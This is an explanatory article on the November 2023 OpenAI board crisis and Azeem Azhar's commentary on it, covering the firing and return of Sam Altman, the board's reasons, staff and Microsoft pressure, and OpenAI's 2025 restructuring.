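# Azeem Azhar on the November 2023 OpenAI board crisis

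## The five days at OpenAI and what Azhar published about them

OpenAI, the San Francisco company behind ChatGPT, lost and regained its chief executive within five days in November 2023. On Friday the 17th, its board dismissed Sam Altman with almost no explanation. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, Microsoft offered Altman a job, and by late on Tuesday the 21st OpenAI had agreed to take him back. Three of the four directors who had voted him out lost their seats. The episode has since become the standard example in discussions of whether a charity can control a company that builds some of the most capable AI. Azeem Azhar, who writes the newsletter Exponential View and hosts a podcast of the same name, was among the many who commented on it.

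Azhar started out as a technology journalist at The Guardian and The Economist, then founded PeerIndex, a start-up that a larger firm bought in 2014. Asians in Tech's *Azeem Azhar* says he invested in more than 30 other start-ups, some of which Microsoft and Amazon later acquired. By 2022, according to the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy's *Azeem Azhar* (2022), his newsletter and podcast reached more than 200,000 people, and the companies he was investing in included AI companies.

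Azhar's first book, *Exponential*, published in September 2021, is about technology outpacing the institutions meant to keep it in check. Five Books' *Books by Azeem Azhar* paraphrases his warning roughly as follows: technology already runs our lives and could overturn them if regulation doesn't catch up. That warning is about public rules, but OpenAI's board was a more unusual institution because technologists had designed it in advance to restrain their own company.

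Azhar had also interviewed Altman at least twice before the crisis. The first interview, *How GPT-3 Is Shaping Our AI Future* (2020), was released on 7 October 2020, and its advertised topics included how governance should change as technology companies grow more powerful. Azhar released it again in *Azeem's Picks* on 3 May 2023 as one of his favourite conversations with AI pioneers. The second was for a television and podcast series he made with Bloomberg Originals. In *Introducing Exponentially with Azeem Azhar*, he announced eight weekly episodes from 6 September 2023, with guests including Altman and Dario Amodei, who runs the rival lab Anthropic. On that schedule, the series would have ended about three weeks before Altman was fired. In his episode, *What Future for AI?*, Altman talked about AI's effect on politics, education and inequality. The interviews and the investments are relevant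 to judging Azhar's commentary, but they don't establish which side he would take.

### A charity in charge of a company

Altman, Greg Brockman and several others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its stated mission is to make sure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people, benefits all of humanity. Training large models turned out to cost far more than donors were likely to give, and a nonprofit can't sell shares to raise the rest.

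So in 2019 OpenAI created a capped-profit subsidiary, a business that could take investors' money and pay them a profit, but only up to a limit. For the first round of investors the limit was 100 times the original stake. Someone who put in $10 million could therefore get back at most $1 billion, and anything above that would go to the charity. (OpenAI expected to set lower multiples for later investors.)

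The charity controlled the subsidiary, so the charity's board had the final say over the whole enterprise, including the choice of chief executive. Investors had a claim on future profits but no vote. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion by 2023 but had no board seat. Brenner, of New York University's Stern School of Business, told Fortune (2023) that this was unusual, because a company whose strategy needs enormous amounts of capital normally gives its investors some say in how it spends the money.

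The same design gave the directors a legal duty to look after the charity's purpose, whereas directors of an ordinary company have to look after the company and its shareholders. In the subsidiary's operating agreement, OpenAI warned investors that they might never see a return and would be wise to think of their money as something like a donation. The board could also decide when OpenAI had reached AGI, and Microsoft's licence covered only systems developed before then. On paper, the directors could therefore destroy most of the company's commercial value if they believed the mission called for it.

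Fan and Nguyen, two law professors who have studied the new corporate forms of AI start-ups, call this a "tandem" structure and attribute it to worries about AI safety. Even Microsoft, which had more money at stake in the arrangement than anyone, promoted it. On 10 November, a week before the firing, its president, Brad Smith, asked a conference audience in Paris whether they would have more confidence in technology from a nonprofit or from a for-profit company under one person's complete control. The Economist, in *OpenAI’s weird governance structure meant investors had no say over Sam Altman*, interpreted this as praise for OpenAI and a dig at Mark Zuckerberg's Meta.

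### Six directors, four votes

The board had been larger. Three directors stepped down earlier in 2023, as Platformer's *The OpenAI saga isn’t over just yet* notes, and nobody replaced them. The software developer Simon Willison (2023), commenting on newspaper reporting from the week of the crisis, wrote that the directors had been fighting for more than a year, notably over who should fill the empty seats. That left six people:

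- Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive
- Greg Brockman, its president and the chairman of the board
- Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist
- Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora
- Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur
- Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology

A majority of the six-member board was four votes. Only four directors remained besides Altman and Brockman, so a move against the two could succeed only if all four supported it. The three outsiders (D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner) therefore needed Sutskever's vote. Toner confirmed the count in 2024, when she spoke of "all four of us who fired him" (Fortune, 2024).

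The three empty seats also mattered, because a full board of nine would have required five votes for a majority. The same four directors would have needed one of the three who had left to vote with them.

The vote removed Altman and Brockman from the board, leaving Sutskever and three outside directors. From Friday afternoon the outsiders had a majority and could outvote Sutskever if he changed his mind, which he had done by Monday.

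### From Friday to Wednesday

The dates below are in California time. Accounts of the crisis often differ by a day because several announcements came late in the evening, and readers in Europe saw them the next morning.

According to the account Brockman posted on the night of Friday 17 November, Sutskever texted Altman on Thursday evening to arrange a call for noon the next day. Every director except Brockman was on the call, and Sutskever told Altman he was being fired. Brockman got his own call less than half an hour later, and OpenAI published its announcement at about the same time. The Mac developer Michael Tsai (2023) quotes the central passage in *Altman and Brockman Out at OpenAI*. After a "deliberative review process", the board had concluded that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and no longer had confidence in him as leader. The announcement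 gave no example of this. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. OpenAI said Brockman would give up the chairmanship but keep his job, but he resigned within hours.

On the first day, it sounded to Tsai as if something really bad had happened, and he couldn't tell whether Brockman had been involved in it or had just disagreed with the other four board members. His reaction was fairly representative of what an outsider could conclude at that point.

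On Saturday OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, told staff that the board had not fired Altman for malfeasance. Talks about Altman's return were under way, and Murati, whom the board had chosen as interim chief executive, was among those pushing to bring him and Brockman back. On Sunday the 19th Altman went to OpenAI's offices to negotiate. The talks failed, and that night the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch, who became OpenAI's third chief executive in three days.

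Just before midnight Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, announced that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft. They were to run a new AI research unit there, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. Nadella said that Microsoft would keep working with OpenAI but would now press for changes to how the board worked.

On Monday the 20th, OpenAI staff signed a letter telling the board that they might quit and follow Altman and Brockman to Microsoft unless the directors reinstated the two men and resigned. Sutskever signed it and wrote publicly that he regretted his part in the board's actions. Accounts differ on the number of signatories because it rose as the letter circulated. Towards AI's *This AI newsletter is all you need #74* puts it at 747 of 770 employees, or 97%, and adds that the board had still not given the staff, the executives or Microsoft a clear reason for its actions.

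By then an article in The Atlantic by Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel had begun to show the company's internal divisions in more detail. Willison, in *Inside the Chaos at OpenAI*, called their reporting outstanding. He thought it strongly supported the theory that the firing grew out of a deep disagreement at OpenAI between people who wanted to bring products to market quickly and people who wanted more safety research and slower progress towards AGI. This was the reporters' reconstruction, and the directors had still not explained their decision.

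On Tuesday the 21st Shear was reportedly threatening to resign as well, unless the directors showed him evidence of wrongdoing by Altman. Late that evening OpenAI announced an "agreement in principle" for Altman to return as chief executive, in a short post that Willison (2023) reproduces under the date of 22 November. The new initial board had three members: Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, as chairman; Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary; and D'Angelo, the only one of the previous six directors to keep a seat. Sutskever, McCauley and Toner were off the board, as were Altman and Brockman for the time being.

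The old board mostly lost, but it won some concessions. Platformer reports that Altman's side originally asked for every director to leave, and that by holding out for a few days the directors kept D'Angelo on the board, won the outgoing members some input into choosing new ones, and secured an independent investigation. Altman formally returned as CEO on 29 November, when OpenAI also said that Microsoft would get a non-voting board observer. He regained his board seat in March 2024, after the investigation had ended.

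### Where Azhar's commentary falls

Two works by Azhar deal with the crisis directly. One is a 2023 essay for his newsletter, "Sam Altman and the Board of Secrets". Its exact date is uncertain, as are the dates of any newsletter issues or shorter posts he wrote during the crisis. This is a real limitation because the available information changed so much within days. A commentator writing on Saturday had only one vague sentence about candour to go on and no reason to expect a staff revolt. By Monday night the same writer would have known about the Microsoft offer and the letter, and by Wednesday about the outcome, which would make it very tempting to treat the board's failure as obvious in advance.

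The other work, Exponential View's 46-minute podcast episode *Understanding the Schism at OpenAI* (2023), is firmly dated to 6 December, two weeks after the deal and one week after Altman formally returned. It opened a run of episodes for business leaders trying to make sense of a year of AI news. Azhar's guest was Hao, who was researching a book about OpenAI. The advertised topics were the ideological split within the company, how OpenAI's conduct related to power in the wider technology industry, and the possible consequences for AI and its regulation. According to the programme notes, Hao explains the ideologies and the power struggles, so the episode's account of the schism is mainly hers. Azhar's choice of subject and guest is some evidence of what he thought important, but not of what he concluded.

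Azhar and Hao at least knew how the affair had ended when they discussed it. They had the staff letter, the terms of the deal and Hao's own reporting from inside the company, but they did not have a full explanation from any of the four directors who had voted. The investigators did not report until March 2024, and Toner gave her detailed public account that May, almost six months after the episode came out.

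## Azhar on the firing and the power of a nonprofit board

Exponential View listed Azhar's essay "Sam Altman and the Board of Secrets" as further reading for the Hao episode, alongside Hao's article for The Atlantic. The title suggests that he wrote about the board's secrecy, but it doesn't show whether he blamed the directors, Altman or the structure. His position on this is undocumented, as is his view of OpenAI's later restructuring. Anyone writing that week had to guess why the directors fired Altman and why they wouldn't explain themselves, but evidence relevant to both questions came out after 2023.

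### Why the directors fired Altman

Emmett Shear, the second interim chief executive, quickly denied that a specific disagreement about safety lay behind the board's decision to fire the chief executive. He had asked about the board's reasons before taking the job. His denial, which Casey Newton discussed that week in Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem*, contradicted a popular guess in the first days that the directors wanted to stop or slow some dangerous piece of research. When Toner (2023) resigned on the evening of 29 November, California time, she wrote that the decision was about "the board's ability to effectively supervise the company" and that the directors had not been trying to slow OpenAI's work.

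Neither of them said what had gone wrong with the supervision. Toner explained it on a podcast in May 2024. She said Altman had for years withheld information from the board, misrepresented what was happening at the company and in some cases lied outright. By her account, the directors learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, and Altman did not tell them that he owned OpenAI's start-up fund, although he presented himself as a director with no financial interest in the company. She said he also gave them inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes more than once. He could offer an innocent-sounding explanation for any single case, she said, but after years of such cases the four directors no longer believed him.

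Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter who wrote a book about OpenAI, describes a case that is easier to check. DeepLearning.AI summarises her account in *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*. In her account, Altman told the board in the winter of 2022 that a safety panel OpenAI ran jointly with Microsoft had approved three new features of GPT-4, but when Toner asked for the paperwork, she found approval for only one. People kept arguing about whether the firing was "about safety" partly because the directors' complaint was that they couldn't rely on what Altman told them about safety.

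The other main evidence is a set of memos by Sutskever. According to *Sam Altman and the Question of Trust at OpenAI* (2026), a summary of Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz's investigation for The New Yorker, Sutskever compiled roughly seventy pages of Slack messages, personnel documents and commentary in the autumn of 2023. He sent them to fellow directors as disappearing messages. In the memos, he accused Altman of misrepresenting facts to executives and directors and of deceiving them about safety procedures. He put "lying" first in a list of Altman's habits. Toner and McCauley thought the memos confirmed concerns they already had.

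Sutskever testified about the memos in October 2025, in the lawsuit that Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, had brought against the company. He said that most of the screenshots in his 52-page memo on Altman had come from Murati, and that he had not checked some of the stories with the people involved. Part of the memo was therefore secondhand, and its length is a poor guide to how many independent witnesses supported it. Toner's complaints about ChatGPT and the start-up fund don't have this weakness, because they concern what Altman told the board itself.

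OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate the crisis. The lawyers interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of their findings, but not a full report. The lawyers found that trust between Altman and the old board had broken down. They concluded that the directors had acted within their broad discretion in dismissing him, but that his conduct had not required it. They also concluded that the decision had not come from concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. Taylor and Summers, who oversaw the review, had both joined the board under the deal that brought Altman back, so there is reason for some caution about the summary's account of him.

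The same two directors answered Toner in The Economist two days after her podcast interview came out. They wrote that OpenAI had released ChatGPT as a research project, using a model that had already been available for more than eight months, and that they had found Altman forthcoming in their own dealings with him. The point about ChatGPT is fair, because few people at the company expected the launch to matter so much, but it doesn't address the charge about safety processes.

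In *OpenAI #12* (2025), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, argues that, on the evidence, either the board had a legal duty to fire Altman or its members are lying about what happened. This seems too strong. The WilmerHale lawyers took a middle position, that the directors honestly distrusted Altman and were entitled to dismiss him but had other choices. For example, they could have commissioned an inquiry first, or put the allegations to him and judged his answers. Whether a milder course would have worked depends on how Altman would have reacted to a warning.

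### The case for secrecy, and its cost

Toner said the board gave no warning because Altman would have done everything in his power to undermine it before it could vote. Sutskever gave a similar reason under oath for using disappearing messages. Altman has since said that he was ready to accept the firing and that other people fought back first. But Farrow and Marantz, whom Zvi quotes at length in *OpenAI #16*, report that Altman flew home to San Francisco the same day and set up what he called a "sort of government-in-exile". His response to the firing doesn't prove what he would have done with a week's notice, but it makes the directors' fear look reasonable.

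That fear can't justify how little the directors said after the vote. By Friday afternoon they had voted and no longer needed secrecy, but they still told staff, investors and the public nothing beyond the line about candour. Newton argued that week that their silence had turned Altman into the hero of the story.

Part of the explanation seems to be that the directors were protecting their sources. In March 2024 The New York Times reported that Murati and Sutskever were both major sources of the information behind the firing. Mowshowitz noted in *OpenAI*, his post on the expanded board, that Murati strongly denied the claims about her. Sutskever's later testimony about the screenshots supports the newspaper's account of where the material came from, although supplying evidence about a chief executive is different from asking a board to dismiss him. Hagey adds that the directors felt unable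 to reveal Murati's role without her permission and had been counting on her to calm the staff.

They had expected more support from other executives too. Time reported in December 2023 that the directors had foreseen pressure from investors and the media but misjudged the reaction inside the company, partly because senior leaders had come to them with concerns about Altman. A commenter preserved the passage under *OpenAI*, Mowshowitz's account of the first weekend. The mistake was serious because the directors had built their case on what insiders told them in private, and their decision could survive only if some of those insiders repeated it in public, which neither Murati nor Sutskever did.

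Mowshowitz thinks the firing was justified but calls its execution botched, and he especially criticizes the failure to disclose information. On the evidence so far, that criticism holds up better than his claim about legal duty. A short list of examples, without names, might not have saved the directors, but it would have given employees something to weigh against their loyalty to Altman and spared outsiders a long wait for an explanation. In *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman’s ‘unconstrained’ relationship with the truth*, an interview about the 2026 investigation, Farrow said that even after good reporting by Hagey and Hao, there had been no definitive understanding of what happened.

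### A fight over the board's own seats

Mowshowitz read the crisis differently on 22 November 2023, the day after the deal. He thought it was a fight for control of OpenAI and its board, and that Altman had started it by trying to remove Toner.

He saw the pretext as a paper that Toner and several Georgetown colleagues published in October 2023 on how governments and companies signal their intentions on AI. They compared OpenAI unfavourably with its rival Anthropic, which had held back its own chatbot rather than add to the excitement around AI. Altman complained that such criticism from a director damaged the company. Toner says he then tried to get her off the board by lying to other directors. Hagey reports, for example, that Altman told Sutskever that McCauley thought Toner should obviously leave, when McCauley had said no such thing.

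A single seat mattered a great deal on a board that small. If Toner had left before the vote, Sutskever, D'Angelo and McCauley would still have had a majority, with three of the five seats. But if Altman had then filled the empty seat with an ally, they would have had only three of six, which isn't a majority. Removing Toner would therefore have protected Altman only once an ally had replaced her, and the directors had good reason to act before that happened.

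Sutskever's testimony fits this part of the argument. He said that for at least a year he had thought about removing Altman, and that he had been waiting until a majority of the board was not obviously friendly to Altman. The departures earlier in 2023 created that majority, and a new appointment could have ended it.

The claim that Altman started the fight is harder to support. Toner dates the dispute over her paper to late October, when the directors were already seriously discussing whether to fire him, and Sutskever's doubts were older still. The attempt to remove her from the board therefore can't have started the directors' distrust. It probably explains why they hurried, and perhaps why they skipped an inquiry, for which the WilmerHale lawyers later faulted them.

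### The right to fire and the power to make it last

The directors had formal control of OpenAI, the legal right to choose its chief executive, which nobody successfully challenged. But they lacked effective control, the ability to keep their decision in place when staff, investors and suppliers resisted it.

The board had plenty of conviction. During the crisis Toner told OpenAI's staff that destroying the company could be consistent with the charity's mission, and she was widely mocked for it. Altman later defended her sincerity in an interview quoted in Zvi's *OpenAI #10*. He disagreed with what the board had done but called her position "what courage of convictions actually looks like". But the threat to destroy OpenAI had less force than it appeared to have on paper, because most of the company's value lay in people who could continue the same work for another employer. If they had left,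 the charity would have kept its mission but lost most of its means of pursuing it, and the research it was worried about would have continued under an owner with no such mission.

*Artificial Intelligence*, part of the Harvard Law Review's 2025 survey of legal developments, describes how OpenAI and Anthropic both gave their boards unusually wide discretion to counterbalance the pressure to maximise profit. The approach resembles the stakeholder theory of corporate governance, which holds that directors should consider employees, customers and the surrounding community as well as shareholders. Yet a powerful investor and an irreplaceable workforce put Altman back in charge. The article suggests that OpenAI may therefore already have drifted far from its original commitments.

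The crisis is awkward for stakeholder theory because employees, one of the groups the theory is supposed to protect, helped to defeat OpenAI's board. Altman's reinstatement is strong evidence that the board was weak, but only modest evidence that the people who overruled it had abandoned OpenAI's mission. Staff who wanted him back may have cared about their shares, but they may also have believed that he was good for the mission, and the directors had given them no evidence to the contrary.

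Toner and McCauley were more pessimistic than the editors. In The Economist in May 2024, they argued that self-governance can't reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives, and they called for governments to regulate AI companies. Both had joined the board thinking that OpenAI's structure might make self-governance work, so their change of mind is some evidence for their conclusion, although they also had an interest in explaining their own defeat.

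### What remains of the charity's control

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a restructuring that would have ended the charity's control of the business and left the charity with a large shareholding. In May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who have legal authority over the charity, the company dropped the plan to end the charity's control. The restructuring that took effect on 28 October 2025 turned the business into OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company legally required to weigh a stated public purpose alongside its shareholders' returns. It also removed the caps on investors' profits. The charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares, worth roughly $130 billion at the time.

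A 26% stake would not normally control a company, but the Foundation also has a special right to appoint and remove all of OpenAI Group's directors, so it can still legally force out a chief executive. It lost some discretion over AGI, because under the October 2025 agreement with Microsoft an independent expert panel would have to verify any announcement that OpenAI had reached AGI.

The two boards were nearly identical when the restructuring took effect. Altman and every other Foundation director except Zico Kolter also sat on the board of OpenAI Group, so they would mostly be supervising themselves. Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee.

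Kolter's committee has four members and can order OpenAI to halt the release of a model, even one the company could otherwise launch. On questions of safety and security, OpenAI Group's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. In November 2025, Kolter declined to tell the Associated Press whether the committee had ever stopped a release.

The power to halt a release is narrower than the power to fire a chief executive, but probably easier to use. A delay can be temporary, the committee can give a technical reason for it, and employees are less likely to resign over a postponed product than over the loss of their leader. However, the committee has to know when a model is dangerous, and much of its information will come from the company's own executives. If Toner's account is right, the old board's trouble began with inaccurate information about safety.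 The right to halt releases is of little use if the committee gets the same kind of information.

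## Azhar on safety, commercial pressure and Microsoft

Azhar's views on safety at OpenAI, the commercial pressure on it and Microsoft's part in the crisis are undocumented, as are any later comments he made on Microsoft's stake. Hao gave her views in two other long interviews at about the time of Altman's return. Those interviews are a fair guide to what she told Azhar's listeners in December, but not to where he agreed with her or challenged her.

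### Two kinds of recruit

Hao traces the split inside OpenAI to the creation of the capped-profit subsidiary. She told Hendrix (2023), in *The Saga at OpenAI*, that some people joined to build and sell products, as they might at any start-up. Others joined because a charity was in charge and could stop the selling if necessary. Both groups had reasonable grounds for their view of what OpenAI was.

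ChatGPT then pushed them apart, because each group thought it proved them right. The product people thought it showed how much money the technology could make and how foolish it would be to lose momentum. The cautious people saw 100 million users using the software in ways nobody at OpenAI had expected, including abusive ones, and concluded that the company should slow down.

The Atlantic article, which Hao and Warzel published on 19 November after interviewing ten current and former employees, made this argument. *A tale of two camps* (Goudarzi, 2023) quotes their description of the firing as "the culmination of a power struggle between the company's two ideological extremes". One extreme was optimistic about technology and keen to sell it quickly, while the other feared that AI posed an existential risk, meaning that it might wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects.

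Hao put Altman and Brockman in the commercial camp. Altman had run Y Combinator, which funds and trains start-ups, and Brockman had been chief technology officer of the payments company Stripe. She put Sutskever in the other camp because he increasingly expected AI to surpass human intelligence soon.

But Sutskever had done as much as anyone to make OpenAI need money. In Big Think's *The chaos inside OpenAI*, Hao says Sutskever believed existing techniques would lead to advanced AI if researchers fed them vastly more data and computer chips. OpenAI adopted that strategy and soon found that a nonprofit couldn't pay for it. Sutskever, Altman and Brockman then designed the capped-profit structure, and when Hao interviewed Sutskever and Brockman a few months later, she found them sincere about it. The two camps were therefore less separate than the phrase "ideological extremes" suggests.

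The article's sources are also a problem, because ten employees can describe a company's mood well but weren't in the boardroom. Three days after the article came out, Hao told Hendrix that "we have no idea, absolutely no idea" why the directors had fired Altman. She didn't know whether Sutskever had started the effort or only delivered the message. It is hard to see how the article could be so confident about what had led up to the firing.

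The staff letter is also hard to reconcile with a large cautious camp at OpenAI, because more than nine in ten employees signed it to demand Altman's return. The camp may have been small by then, since several of its leading members had left around the end of 2020 to found Anthropic. Or many cautious employees may have been angrier at the directors than they were worried about Altman.

Still, the split between the factions was real, whether or not it caused the firing. Hao predicted on 22 November that the factions would survive the deal and that there would be more trouble, and she was right. In May 2024 Sutskever left OpenAI, as did Jan Leike, who had led its research on controlling superhuman AI with him. Leike wrote as he left that safety had taken a back seat to products.

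### How far Shear's denial goes

Less than a day after taking the job, Shear (2023) denied that a "specific disagreement on safety" had led to the firing, and wrote that the board's reasoning was "completely different from that". He added that he wasn't crazy enough to take the job without the board's support for commercialising OpenAI's models.

Shear would have been an odd choice of successor if the directors had wanted to stop the company from selling products. But he was relying on what they had told him, and he had customers and a furious staff to calm. In the same post he promised to hire an independent investigator to look into the whole process, so he evidently didn't think he had the full story.

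Ezra Klein, a New York Times columnist, came to the same view more slowly. New Savanna's *The OpenAI Affair and the Nature of Business* (2023) quotes him saying on his podcast that people on both sides had told him safety hadn't caused the dispute, and that for some time he hadn't believed them. Agreement between opponents is better evidence than Shear's word alone, but it isn't conclusive, because neither side had much to gain that week from a story about dangerous products. Such a story would have made Altman look reckless and the directors look hostile to their own company's work.

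Shear denied only a "specific" disagreement, such as one over whether a certain model was safe to release, so much of Hao's account could still be true. The directors may have worried about safety in general, and this worry may have made them less willing to put up with a chief executive they couldn't trust. Silicon UK's *Shear Takes Over As OpenAI Interim Chief, Promises Independent Probe* includes both his denial and a Bloomberg report, from one unnamed source, that Altman and the board had disagreed about safety, commercialisation and the speed of development. Those disagreements could have existed without being the reason for the dismissal.

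Sutskever's explanation to staff connects the two accounts. He reportedly told them that Altman's behaviour had undermined the board's ability to supervise AI development. Directors who think they may one day have to halt a dangerous project need accurate information from the chief executive more than directors who mainly review sales figures do. Sutskever also defended the firing to The Information as "the board doing its duty to the mission of the nonprofit", a remark Read repeats in *The interested normie's guide to OpenAI drama*.

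The accounts conflict if the Atlantic article means that the cautious camp fired Altman to slow OpenAI down. Toner and Shear both denied that. D'Angelo, who ran a technology company and isn't obviously in the cautious camp, also voted for the firing. It seems more likely that the directors voted to fire Altman because they distrusted him, and that the split determined how much was at stake.

Hao's later reporting fits this better than her first article did. In 2025, after interviewing more than 90 current and former employees, she wrote that Altman had seemingly tried to bypass safety processes to save time. Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?* also relays her report that Sutskever told three directors he didn't think Altman should have "the finger on the button for AGI". Sutskever was objecting to Altman personally, and could have said the same of a chief executive who released products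 slowly.

Hendrix was suspicious of the safety story for a different reason. He thought rumours of a frightening breakthrough worked as marketing, because they made OpenAI's products seem powerful. The rumours may have had that effect, but Shear tried to stop them within three days of the firing, so the company is unlikely to have been encouraging them.

### Why almost everyone signed

The directors could probably have survived a week of bad press, but they couldn't survive losing the staff, and support for the letter grew very quickly. Goudarzi counted more than 500 signatories on Monday. By the middle of that afternoon, more than 95 percent of the staff had signed, according to Platformer, and the final share was about 97 percent.

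Hao described how the employees' mood changed over the weekend. At first they were confused and wondered what Altman had done. They became frightened when Brockman and three senior researchers quit, because many of them respected Brockman, a founder, and his leaving made the firing look like a grab for power. Their fear turned into anger as the directors kept refusing to explain themselves. Many employees had organised their lives around OpenAI's mission and thought they were owed a reason.

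OpenAI's employees also had a lot of money at stake. Hao, citing Bloomberg, put average pay at roughly $800,000 to $1 million a year, with perhaps 60 percent of it in stock. On those figures, a typical employee received around half a million dollars a year in stock that would be worth nothing if OpenAI collapsed. Some had bought houses counting on that stock. Others were on US work visas and might have had to leave the country with their families if they didn't quickly find another employer.

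Investors led by the venture capital firm Thrive Capital were also preparing to buy some of that stock from employees, at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. The firing put the sale in doubt, but it went ahead after Altman came back.

Microsoft's offer made the threat to resign believable. People who quit together normally take a huge risk, since they give up their pay and may not all find work. But the letter said Microsoft had assured the signatories that it had jobs for everyone at OpenAI, and Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, publicly promised to match their pay. Each signature also made the next one easier, because nobody wants to be left behind. By Monday afternoon, an employee with mild doubts about Altman had little reason not to sign, so the 97 percent signature rate probably overstates how strongly people felt about him.

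Commercial pressure only partly explains the staff's actions. The money explains why they were so alarmed, and the Microsoft offer explains why they could risk a fight, but neither fully explains why they wanted Altman back in particular. If they had cared only about their salaries, Microsoft's promise would have largely settled the matter, so loyalty and anger must have counted too.

OpenAI's 2019 structure helped create the problem. Before then, according to Hao, the organization kept losing researchers to Google and DeepMind, which paid more. A subsidiary that could issue stock let it compete. The founders had denied investors a vote so that money wouldn't control the charity's decisions, but they then gave nearly all employees a financial reason to resist any decision that might ruin the company.

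### Microsoft's position in November 2023

Despite the money it had put into OpenAI, Microsoft learned of the firing too late to influence it. Nadella's public response was "Surprises are bad" (Jones, 2023, *After being blindsided by Sam Altman firing, Satya Nadella vows OpenAI governance*). Microsoft then led the investors who explored putting Altman back in his job, according to The Week's *Inside Sam Altman's 'extraordinary firing' from OpenAI*.

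Microsoft had more influence than its lack of a vote suggests. Hao told Hendrix that OpenAI ran exclusively on Microsoft's data centres and that Microsoft had an exclusive licence to OpenAI's technology. Hendrix added that much of the latest $10 billion investment was computing capacity, which made it almost a barter. Any chief executive the directors chose would still have to train and run the models on Microsoft's machines.

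Microsoft also depended on OpenAI. It was selling Azure, its cloud computing service, partly on the promise that customers would get access to OpenAI's models. Its shares fell 1.7 percent on the Friday and rose 2.1 percent to a record on the Monday, after Nadella said he was hiring Altman. Microsoft was worth nearly $3 trillion, so Friday's fall amounted to about $50 billion, several times what it had committed to OpenAI. Share prices move for many reasons, though, and the news broke shortly before the market closed on Friday. Hao thought Nadella's aim throughout was to assure customers and shareholders that Microsoft would keep its access to the technology, whoever ended up running OpenAI.

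The technology analyst Ben Thompson thought on the Monday that Nadella had won outright. In Stratechery's *OpenAI’s Misalignment and Microsoft’s Gain*, he called the hiring of Altman and Brockman "a phenomenal outcome for Microsoft". Microsoft already had a perpetual licence to OpenAI's technology and now seemed about to get the people who had built it. But it never got them, because Altman was on his way back to OpenAI by Tuesday night. Meyer (2023) assesses the actual result in *The OpenAI outcome is pretty ideal for Microsoft*.

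Meyer's judgement is safer, although "ideal" is generous. Microsoft kept its supplier, its licence and a chief executive it liked. It also avoided the cost of hiring some 700 people and the attention from competition authorities that this would have attracted. But it still didn't control OpenAI, and in July 2024 it gave up even its non-voting observer seat on the board while regulators were examining the relationship.

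Hendrix described OpenAI after the deal as "very much under the puppet strings of Microsoft". That overstates Microsoft's control, since OpenAI's directors had just fired the chief executive without consulting Microsoft and then, on the Sunday, refused to take him back.

Hao cared less about who had won than about how few people could change the direction of a technology that affects everyone. She argued that a handful of directors, and then a slightly wider circle of investors, had been able to do so while nearly everyone else could only watch. She thought governments were making this worse by relying on AI companies for advice on how to regulate them. As she described it, every office in Washington talks to the companies first and then consults its own list of others, such as unions or small businesses. Only the companies are on every list, so their views get repeated the most, and changing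 OpenAI's directors would not fix that.

### Microsoft's stake and rights since October 2025

After the restructuring of 28 October 2025, Microsoft owned roughly 27 percent of OpenAI Group, slightly more than the OpenAI Foundation. According to the companies' joint announcement (OpenAI, 2025), the stake was worth about $135 billion, around ten times what Microsoft had committed by 2023. Without dilution from OpenAI's recent funding rounds, it would have been 32.5 percent.

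Under the old licence, the directors could in principle have cut Microsoft off from later models by announcing that OpenAI had reached AGI. The more important change in the 2025 agreement removed most of that power. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products would last until 2032, even if the new expert panel verified such an announcement.

Verified AGI would still have ended Microsoft's revenue-sharing arrangement with OpenAI and Azure's exclusive right to offer OpenAI's models to software developers. Microsoft would also have lost its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, though those rights were due to expire in 2030 anyway.

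Both companies gained freedom in other areas. Microsoft could pursue AGI alone or with other partners. It gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing, so OpenAI could look for other suppliers, though OpenAI also agreed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services.

OpenAI soon used this freedom to make a deal with Amazon, Microsoft's main rival in cloud computing. Microsoft published a joint statement in which it and OpenAI said that the October terms hadn't changed. They said that developers' basic requests to OpenAI's models, which the service handles without any memory of earlier requests, would run on Azure even when OpenAI worked with Amazon.

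OpenAI and Microsoft amended their agreement on 27 April 2026 to give each other more flexibility. OpenAI (2026) described Microsoft as its "primary cloud partner", so the exclusive rights of October 2025 aren't a reliable guide to the present arrangement.

OpenAI has meanwhile become a much larger part of Microsoft's business. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports that OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion of revenue in the three months to the end of September 2026. That was about 11 percent of Microsoft's total, and more than it made from either Xbox or search and advertising. If the Foundation's directors dismissed a chief executive as abruptly as their predecessors did, Microsoft would still have no vote, and it would have far more to lose than it did in 2023.
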